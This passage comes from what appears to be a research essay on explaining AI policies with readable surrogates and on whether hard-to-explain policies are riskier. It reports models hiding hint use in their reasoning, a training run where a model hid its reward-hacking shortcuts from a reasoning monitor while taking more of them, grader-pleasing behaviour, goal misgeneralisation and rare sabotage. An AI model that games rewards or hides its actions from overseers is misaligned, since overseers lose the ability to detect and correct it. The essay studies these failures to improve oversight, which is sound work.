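Ameisen and colleagues therefore explain one prompt at a time. They take the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the useful measure is how much of the calculation passes through readable features rather than corrections. Researchers can check the explanation by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as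 expected.

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It works best on short prompts where one output token captures the behaviour, such as the answer to a two-step factual question. Long prompts and long chains of reasoning are harder, which is a serious limitation for agents. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it wouldn't explain why the copying head in Friedman and colleagues' experiment copies one earlier word rather than another.

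The features themselves may not be unique. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of extracting features from a network, can learn different features for the same model when they start training from different random numbers. Two overseers could then have different lists of concepts for one policy, and neither list would necessarily be wrong. An overseer who found no feature for deception in one list therefore couldn't conclude much from that.

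### The model's own explanations

A language model can also explain its behaviour in words. Researchers judge such an explanation as a surrogate by testing whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model recommends against a loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low. A reader would expect a different recommendation if the income were much higher. If the model still recommends against the loan at the higher income, the explanation has misled the reader.

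Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran tests of this kind on 18 models, using 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. They measured how much of the gap to perfect accuracy was closed when predictions were made with the explanation. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% closes 30% of the gap. The models' own explanations closed between 11% and 37% of it. These explanations were more useful than ones written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, which the averages do not show.

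Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another kind of account. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that gave an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned that the model had used the hint.

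### A penalty that made written reasoning less faithful

During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reading the model's written reasoning can help them notice it, because the reasoning often describes the shortcut before the model takes it.

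*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

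If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the number of those typical features did, the figures for every 100 initial shortcuts would be roughly as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would see a fall of about 10%, and one who counted hacking-related terms would see a fall of 61%. Both would think the model was improving, even though it was taking about a quarter more shortcuts overall and four times as many that it didn't mention.

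The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which ordinary training can also produce. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Cheng also reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling their written reasoning. A model with this ability could more easily write reasoning that doesn't match its actions. But a benchmark for the ability doesn't measure how often a model uses it to hide something.

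In Google's run, the written reasoning became a worse guide when the model was under pressure to leave out exactly the behaviour that an overseer would want to know about. Brittleness doesn't explain the decline, since nothing in the reported figures suggests that the model's actions had become more sensitive to small changes of input. A test of the reasoning on ordinary tasks, where there was no such behaviour to leave out, could easily have missed the decline.

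### Errors that vary from run to run

A surrogate can predict an agent's mistakes more easily if the agent makes the same ones each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent language models' errors are. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

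Their measure, error-incoherence, has a simple interpretation on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software and unit tests check the results. Suppose an agent passes a particular test in a share p of its runs. Its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. Over many tests, it is therefore roughly the chance that an agent that failed a test in one run would pass it if it tried again.

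If that chance is close to zero, a short rule such as "the agent always mishandles time zones" may describe the failures well. If it is 50%, even a perfect surrogate can only give an overseer the odds that the next attempt will fail.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run.

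The trend might only reflect difficulty, since harder questions tend to need more reasoning. To check, Hägele and colleagues split runs on the same question at the median length. The longer runs had substantially less consistent errors but about the same accuracy. One commenter called the general trend trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence. On a single unit test, an agent that fails more often has lower error-incoherence.

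Long reasoning may still be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the comparison within questions, which is that a long argument may justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model is answering. Under either explanation, an overseer could treat unusually long reasoning as a warning that a one-rule summary of the agent's errors may fit badly.

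Some of the measured variance is brittleness, meaning that the answer changes when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 runs used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each set. Changes caused by switching the examples are brittleness, while changes between runs with the same examples come from random sampling. A surrogate that took the examples into account could in principle predict the changes due to brittleness but not those due to sampling. Error-incoherence combines the two, so it can't serve as a flip rate, but one could be calculated from the same runs.

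The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally or less consistent errors on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small Transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

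In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that consistency stayed the same or improved as model size increased in most of the experiments. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors replied that the relationship with size is complex, but the relationship with length is extremely robust.

RobertM mainly objects to the conclusion that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A model with almost no error can still have very high error-incoherence, because it measures only how the remaining error is divided. Another author accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. They also pointed out that the study doesn't measure whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with each other.

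That omission matters for surrogates. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in one run out of a hundred, always in the same way and for the same purpose. Its error-incoherence is 99%, because it would almost certainly succeed if it tried a sabotaged task again. Yet its behavior in the bad runs is easy to understand and can be described exactly in one sentence. An overseer would still struggle to predict when the sabotage will happen, and might need rare-event sampling to see it at all.

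## Does difficulty of explanation track risk?

An agent that occasionally sabotages its task, always in the same way, counts against the conjecture's second claim, that brittle policies most need oversight, and its third, that good surrogates are concentrated among low-risk policies. Whether these claims hold overall depends on how common such agents are compared with agents that are both brittle and dangerous.

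### Brittle policies with high and low stakes

Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings can make a language model far more likely to grant a harmful request. Such a model is brittle and dangerous, and a simple rule such as "refuses requests about weapons" would describe it badly, as the conjecture predicts.

Many other brittle policies can't do any damage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting parts of their memory. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields by one or three pixels, a shift people often don't notice.

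Blüml and colleagues tested agents from several training algorithms on altered versions of 17 games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall than on the originals. In a comparison on 15 games, people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust deep-learning agent, lost more than half its performance on 10. These agents need almost no oversight, because the worst they can do is lose a game. However, the study measured scores, not how often an agent's action changed (its flip rate), and an alteration such as stopping every car is much larger than the random noise used to measure a flip rate.

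Smooth policies, whose actions rarely change under small random changes to the input, can also be harmless. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision tree extracted from an agent that skis between pairs of flags. In one state, the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Small input changes can alter this rule's action only near the threshold, and the distance to a flag is something a skier should consider.

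### An agent that runs past the coin

The conjecture is hardest to reconcile with policies that are both smooth and dangerous. The clearest examples come from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached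 it.

The short description "move right and avoid obstacles" predicts where the agent will go. A small tree might still fail to copy its individual actions, because the agent plays from pixels and the timing of a jump may depend on fine details. Langosco and colleagues didn't measure a flip rate or fit a tree. But the unwanted part of the behaviour, running past the coin, is consistent and easy to describe.

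Missing a coin harms nobody, but the same kind of failure could be worse in a more capable system. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways AI systems can become misaligned, and uses the coin experiment to illustrate it.

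High fidelity can't rule out this kind of failure. Suppose an overseer has two surrogates for the agent, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end". On the training levels they always choose the same actions, so they have the same fidelity. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can show which is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

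Giving more weight to critical states might not help either. The CoinRun agent also learned to estimate the reward it could expect from each state. Langosco and colleagues checked these estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. A method that uses these estimates to find critical states would therefore not single out the moment when the agent runs past the coin.

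Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other games:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

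*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the keys-and-chests task again to check that low scores didn't only reflect incompetence. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The results suggest the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal.

More varied training makes the problem less common. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The maze agent's behaviour was harder to change, and it continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

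### A readable tree that exposed a flaw in Pong

Researchers found that the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal by changing the game, while Delfosse and colleagues found a similar flaw in Pong by reading a surrogate. They trained a small network on descriptions of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then used VIPER to convert the network into a decision tree.

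The tree positioned the agent's paddle mainly by comparing it with the opponent's paddle, and made little use of the ball's position. This strategy works in ordinary play because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

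Ordinary agents that play from pixels failed in the same way. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. The tree was more informative because it showed how the agent used each object. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

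The tree could reveal the flaw only because its inputs included the opponent's position. A tree given only the ball's position might have matched the agent's ordinary play almost as well, because the two positions are so closely correlated. It would then have had high fidelity while wrongly suggesting that the agent relied on the ball's position.

In another game, Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues' agent instead stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earns more points. Here the agent pursued the goal its reward specified, but the reward was a poor match for the game's purpose. Its behaviour was again easy to describe.

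### Simple descriptions of misaligned language models

Two lines of work from 2026 suggest that short descriptions can also capture some risky behaviour in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model tries to please whoever grades it. Researchers train copies of the model on invented documents that give different accounts of what the grader and another party prefer, and compare the copies' behaviour. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, often followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers.

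"Do what the grader prefers" is a very short surrogate for behaviour that developers have good reason to worry about. A model can follow this rule without mentioning the grader. But "often" allows many exceptions, and a change in behaviour between two copies doesn't measure how many individual actions the rule predicts.

The other line of work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found a single direction in the model's internal activity separating a misaligned model from its original version. Removing this direction from every layer cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it from one layer cut the share to 4%.

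A single direction therefore accounts for much of the misbehaviour, but it may not be a full explanation. Removing it from the changes training made to the model's parameters reduced the share only to 13%. The researchers who found the direction also warned that its effectiveness doesn't rule out a more complicated representation. An overseer who can suppress a behaviour may still be unable to predict which questions will trigger it.

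### Errors that repetition can catch

If future AI failures are mostly inconsistent, as Hägele and colleagues predict, agents that are hard to predict will cause much of the harm, and the second claim will look stronger.

Their experiments are less informative about agents with the wrong goal, because they mostly used tasks with clear correct answers. They divide bias, the consistent part of a model's error, into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that where developers specify the objective badly, it would dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. The tasks that allowed the cleanest measurements therefore left out one of the main sources of consistent, harmful behaviour.

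They also found that averaging several answers reduces inconsistent errors (variance) but not consistent ones (bias). With o4-mini on science questions, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose inconsistent errors, but a model with a consistent wrong goal will give the same bad answer each time. For errors of equal size and frequency, the consistent ones therefore leave more work for an overseer. Repetition is much less useful once an agent acts in the world, because nobody can go back to before it deleted a file and have it choose again, so inconsistent agents that can take irreversible actions still need close supervision.

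### Copies are worse where classifiers make mistakes

In some experiments, surrogates are worst where the model is least reliable. These experiments compare results across inputs to the same model, so they test the conjecture only within a single policy.

Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, studied model extraction on two standard sets of small photographs. They saved the original network after each of 100 rounds of training, and called an image hard if the network kept changing its label for the image until late in training. Hard images were mostly near the borders between categories, where a small change to the image is more likely to change the label. One network correctly labelled 99.9% of the easiest group of images but 55% of the hardest.

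They then trained copies with four extraction methods, using 50,000 queries each. Every copy's fidelity fell as the images became harder. Fidelity was also much higher on images that the original labelled correctly than on those it got wrong.

The published totals put limits on the size of this difference. On the set with ten categories, the original classified about 94.36% of the test images correctly and 5.64% incorrectly. The best copy was right on about 79.86% and agreed with the original on 81.36%. Since agreement exceeds accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, the copy must have repeated the original's mistake on at least 1.5% of all images. Each repeated mistake beyond that requires another image that the copy got right and the original got wrong. Both kinds of image must fit within the 5.64% that the original got wrong, so the copy repeated its mistake on at most 3.57% of all images. The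 copy's fidelity was therefore between 82% and 85% where the original was right, and between 27% and 63% where it was wrong.

Part of this gap would appear even if the copy had learned nothing specific about the original. Two good classifiers agree whenever both are right, but a classifier that makes a mistake can give any of nine wrong labels. The copies also had the same design as the original network, so the experiment doesn't test readable surrogates. Still, an overseer who relied on such a copy would be most likely to be misled when the original makes mistakes.

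Blüml and colleagues provide weaker evidence of a link across different agents. The decision-tree agents that Delfosse and colleagues developed lost only about 20% of their performance on the altered Atari games, less than any other type. But these agents receive a list of objects instead of pixels, so a change of colour, for instance, hardly affects them. Much of their robustness could therefore come from this input rather than from the tree structure.

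### Surrogates that fit some groups of people worse

A model that makes decisions about people can be riskier for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* measures whether surrogates are also less faithful for some groups, using four datasets that cover income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

The largest gaps were in the bar exam data, which covered five racial groups. For a neural network's predictions, fidelity for the worst-served group was below the overall figure by:

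- 21.4 percentage points with LIME, which fits a separate linear surrogate around each person;
- 13.5 points with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input;
- 11.5 points with a small decision tree.

On the other three datasets, the tree's fidelity to the neural network was at most about one point lower for the worst-served group than overall.

Fidelity gaps tended to be largest for the least fair models. The researchers measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the model makes a given prediction. With only four datasets, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, so they also trained fairer models. On the bar exam data, this cut the parity gap from 14 to 9 percentage points, and the tree's average fidelity gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points.

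This experiment comes close to testing the conjecture, because the researchers reduced a risk and then checked whether a surrogate fitted better. But the result depends on how fit is measured. When they instead compared how well the tree reproduced the model's ranking of people, the gap between groups rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. Fairness training can also make a model trivial to copy. When the researchers reduced the parity gap to about 1%, the model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, so a surrogate with one leaf could match nearly all of its predictions.

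None of these experiments measured brittleness, and a surrogate's poor fit for a group has other possible causes. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) investigates four: small samples, different distributions of inputs, different relationships between inputs and outcomes, and missing variables. A surrogate may fit a group badly because the data contain few of its members, although the group with the worst fit wasn't always a minority. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) addresses brittleness more directly. It suggests that if explanations are less stable for one group, the model may also be less stable for that group.

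A poor fit can also hide the unfairness. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, while its surrogate approves 55% and 50%. The real gap is 20 percentage points, but the surrogate shows only 5. A theorem in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* implies that the missing part of the gap always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here those errors are −5 points for A and +10 for B, a difference of 15. A surrogate with the same average error for both groups would show the gap correctly even if it were often wrong about individuals.

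### How selection depends on where the risk is

An invented example shows how the second and third claims are related. Of 100 policies, 70 are smooth and 30 are brittle. Researchers find acceptable surrogates for 90% of the smooth policies and 20% of the brittle ones, or 69 policies in total (63 + 6). Twenty of the 100 policies are high-risk. The example also assumes that, among equally brittle policies, risk doesn't affect whether a surrogate fits.

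If 15 of the 20 high-risk policies are brittle, then on average 3 of those 15 and 4.5 of the other 5 pass, for a total of 7.5 out of 20, or 37.5%. The remaining 61.5 passes come from the 80 low-risk policies, so their pass rate is 77%. The table also shows results for other numbers.

| Brittle policies among the 20 high-risk ones | High-risk policies that pass | Low-risk policies that pass | High-risk share of policies that pass | High-risk share of policies that fail |
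|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37.5% | 77% | 11% | 40% |
| 6 | 69% | 69% | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 90% | 64% | 26% | 6% |

If six of the high-risk policies are brittle, they are exactly as likely to be brittle as the rest, and there is no selection effect. If none are brittle, as when every dangerous agent competently pursues a simple wrong goal, the effect is reversed and policies with good surrogates are riskier than average. Evidence that brittle policies are hard to imitate can't show which of the three rows is closest to reality, because they are equally hard to imitate in all of them. Nobody has counted how many high-risk policies are brittle.

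### Three explanations for the same record

The published successes mostly involve games and simulated machines that can do little harm. The selection effect could explain this, but so could two other effects.

A surrogate for a risky policy might pass on average but miss the states where the policy does harm. The policy would then be recorded as successfully explained, and perhaps as safe. Alternatively, researchers may mostly choose easy, low-risk tasks. If they try 90 low-risk policies and 10 high-risk ones, and 69% of each group pass, about 62 of the successes will be low-risk and 7 will be high-risk, even though risk had no effect on fit. Unpublished failures would make the record still harder to interpret.

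Each of these effects needs a different response. If risky policies have no surrogate, overseers need other tools for them. If the surrogates miss harmful states, overseers need better tests. If researchers have mainly worked on easy tasks, they should study harder ones.

### A study that would tell them apart

To separate these effects, researchers need a large set of policies whose risk they have measured without the surrogates. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) shows how to build such a set for one kind of risk. It trains 1,155 classifiers with a wide range of demographic parity gaps by adding a term to the training objective that either penalises or rewards the gap. It then measures each classifier's gap on a separate sample of 10,000 data points. The paper uses this set to test how well an auditor can estimate the gap from a limited number of queries, but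 the same approach would work for surrogates.

For agents, CoinRun offers a way to vary risk and brittleness separately. Changing the share of training levels with randomly placed coins would change how often agents learn the wrong goal, and a smoothness penalty would change how brittle they are. Combining the two should produce all four kinds of policy. Missing the coin would only stand in for harm, so the study should also include tasks such as simulated driving, where crashes have an obvious cost. It could work as follows:

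1. Define harm for each task before training any agents.
2. Train many agents with different combinations of settings, then match them by performance and measure their flip rates, as in the missing smoothing experiment.
3. Measure how often each agent does harm and how bad the harm is, using separate test runs that include unfamiliar situations. Count how much of the harm a simple automatic check would have prevented.
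4. Fit the same kind of surrogate to every policy, and apply a pass mark chosen in advance.
5. Measure fidelity separately in ordinary states and in states where the agent does harm.
6. Publish the results for every policy, including the failures.

The people who measure risk shouldn't see the surrogates. If they rated an agent as risky because its behaviour was hard to summarise, the study would find a link between risk and poor fit whether or not one existed.

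If the selection effect is real, high-risk policies will pass less often than low-risk ones. If the difference disappears among policies with similar flip rates, brittleness probably explains it. If it remains, something else, such as task difficulty, makes those policies both risky and hard to copy. If surrogates instead miss the risky states, high-risk policies may pass as often as the others, but their surrogates will have lower fidelity where the agents do harm. If neither pattern appears, the choice of easy tasks more likely explains the published record. Researchers could check this by asking teams which agents they had tried to explain but had not published results for.

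The study wouldn't need many policies to detect a strong effect. If the pass rates were 37.5% and 77%, about 24 policies in each risk group would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. If they were 59% and 69%, it would take about 360 per group. Policies trained on the same task tend to be similar, so researchers would need a range of tasks as well as many agents.

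### Poor fit as a warning

An overseer might investigate every policy that has no acceptable surrogate. In the example of 100 policies, this rule always flags 31. If 15 of the 20 high-risk policies are brittle, the rule catches 12.5 of the 20 on average, with 18.5 false alarms. If six are brittle, it catches 6.2, no more than flagging 31 policies at random would. If none are brittle, it catches only two, and the overseer would do better to investigate the policies that do have acceptable surrogates.

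Brittleness is only one of many reasons a surrogate may fit a harmless policy poorly and raise a false alarm. The policy may use a simple rule that the surrogate's inputs can't express, as with the drones whose trees improved once they could split on distances. It may also choose its actions partly at random, or base its decisions on too many inputs for a small tree. Before treating a poor fit as a sign of danger, an overseer can try other inputs and other types of surrogate. If one of them fits well, the poor fit came from the original surrogate.

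Missed warnings are harder to deal with because nothing prompts the overseer to look further. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested a related kind of warning in CoinRun by letting agents ask a supervisor for help. Help consistently improved performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin, so moving the coin didn't prompt the agent to ask. A surrogate built from the same internal features couldn't represent the coin either.

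Overseers can also compare a surrogate with its agent during use and investigate when the two disagree. If the surrogate for the CoinRun agent is "go to the coin", they will disagree on the first level where the coin has been moved, but only once the agent has run past the coin. A surrogate that says "go to the right-hand end" may never disagree with the agent, so someone has to read it and notice that it leaves out the coin.

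## Making the policy simpler, or running the surrogate instead

An overseer who receives a finished policy can only look for a surrogate that fits it, but a developer can also reward the policy during training for being easy to explain. Or the developer can let the readable surrogate choose the actions itself, so that its fidelity to the original network no longer matters for safety. If either approach works with only minor drawbacks, developers can choose how hard a policy is to explain, and they don't have to deploy risky agents that nobody can explain.

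### Penalising networks that need large trees

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, train networks with a penalty called tree regularisation. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length

To find the path length, they run the network on a reference set of inputs, fit a decision tree to its yes-or-no predictions, and compute the average number of splits an input passes through. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours short paths.

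Training normally requires calculating how a small change to each parameter would change the total. This is impossible with a tree-fitting routine, because it makes all-or-nothing choices. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the main network's parameters, and update it as the main network changes. On a speech task, this added only about 4% to the average training time.

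Wu and colleagues tested the method on speech recordings and on the records of patients with HIV or sepsis. The sepsis data covered 11,786 people in intensive care, with 35 measurements an hour. The networks predicted outcomes such as death and the need for a ventilator, and were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At average path lengths of 2 to 10, tree-regularised networks scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with standard penalties on the size of their weights, and they generally did better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

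Simpler networks still predicted less well. A tree-regularised network needed an average path length of 60 to reach an AUC of 0.88 on the ventilator task, while Wu and colleagues consider paths of up to about 25 short enough to follow by hand. They reduced the length to 28 by combining the network with a simpler model that sorts each patient's hours into a few types.

The fitted trees matched their networks' predictions on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. A doctor who read the tree that predicted deaths in hospital noticed that it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This suggested that variables missing from the data had affected training.

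The penalty is small for complicated behaviour that occurs rarely. Wu and colleagues chose average path length over total tree size partly because a good tree may need complicated logic for a few outliers. If 99% of inputs pass through 3 splits and 1% pass through 100, the average is still below 4. An agent could therefore score well on this measure while behaving in a complicated and dangerous way on that 1% of inputs.

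A later version of the method, described in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), could help with this. It addresses cases where one tree fits the whole network badly. Meaningful regions of the input are chosen in advance, and the network is encouraged to resemble a small tree in each. For an agent, a developer could make the known critical states a separate region, so that the penalty doesn't average them with all the other states.

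### Penalising networks that local explanations fit badly

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, apply the same idea to local surrogates. For each training input, their method, ExpO:

1. samples points close to the input;
2. runs the network on them;
3. fits a linear formula to the network's outputs;
4. adds the formula's average squared error, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity that training minimises.

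On seven regression datasets, this reduced the error of local explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. The networks' own predictions were about as accurate as before or slightly better. On a task of predicting deaths in hospital, the full method didn't affect accuracy, while a version that needs less computation and varies one input at a time lowered it slightly.

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. They needed 8.0 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.5 with an ordinary one. Some participants preferred the ordinary model, apparently because its erratic predictions sometimes landed in the target range by luck.

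The error of a linear explanation depends on how much the function varies after subtracting its linear part. Steepness alone therefore doesn't make a network hard to explain linearly, and even a very steep linear model can be explained perfectly.

Making a network easier to explain in one form can make it harder to explain in another. Plumb and colleagues point out that linear explanations fit small decision trees poorly, so local linear explanations may also work poorly for a network that tree regularisation has made tree-like.

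These experiments used predictive models, not agents. Shymanski and Sen (2026) report in *SARL* that training can make an agent's actions easier or harder for a small decision tree to predict. How hard a policy is to explain therefore depends partly on how developers train it, as well as on the task.

That weakens the link, in both directions, between how easy a policy is to explain and how risky it is. Rewarding a policy during training for fitting a small tree doesn't necessarily make it safer. A penalty on complexity could even favour the wrong goal. In CoinRun, "go right" is a simpler rule than "go to the coin" because it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin.

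### How a solver checks a tree

When a tree controls the agent, anything proved about the tree also holds for the agent. Each leaf gives a region of states and the action the agent takes there. Given a model of how actions change the state, a solver can work out the next states for a whole set of starting states.

Suppose a tree with one split controls a heater, turning it on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The temperature rises by one degree a minute when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The room starts between 18.5 and 20.5 degrees and must stay between 18 and 21.

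1. The solver cuts the starting range at 20, where the tree's action changes.
2. Temperatures from 18.5 to 20 rise to between 19.5 and 21. Those from 20 to 20.5 fall to between 19 and 19.5. After one minute, every possible temperature is therefore between 19 and 21.
3. The solver repeats the process. Temperatures from 19 to 20 rise to between 20 and 21, and those from 20 to 21 fall to between 19 and 20.

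Once the temperature is between 19 and 21, it stays there. This proves that the heater can never break the rule, which no number of test runs could do.

*VESPA* (2026) checks tree policies in a similar way, following boxes of states for a fixed number of steps. The number of boxes can grow quickly. A tree with 16 leaves would produce about a trillion in ten steps if every box overlapped every leaf, though in practice most boxes touch only a few. Real dynamics also bend boxes into other shapes, which solvers often enclose in slightly larger boxes. The proof remains valid, but the solver may report violations that no real state would reach.

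A neural network is harder to check because the solver must also bound the outputs of its units over each region. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) avoids this by using controllers that take one fixed action in each region. When a check fails, the method uses the failure to determine how to repair the controller.

### Proving that a Pong player never loses

Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong game shows what such a proof can add to testing. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so if the paddle never misses, a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps. Because the ball is then back in the upper half, a proof for one round trip also covers every later one.

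In each region of states, the tree and the ball both follow linear rules, so Bastani and colleagues could write the problem as a formula and use a solver to search for a starting state from which the paddle misses. The solver found the failure near the edge of the screen, which had not shown up in test games even though the scores were perfect.

Bastani and colleagues repaired the controller in two ways. They added a split at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problem region and, separately, lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. They had no way of knowing whether the original network, which lacked this flaw, had others.

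Their other proofs are narrower. For cart-pole, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They couldn't prove that their tree would always win at the real Atari Pong because they had no model of the game's dynamics. Instead, they took five states and measured how far the inputs could shift at each one without changing the action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

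A proof also covers only the property someone thought to specify. A solver might prove that a CoinRun agent never touches an enemy, but the agent could still run past the coin.

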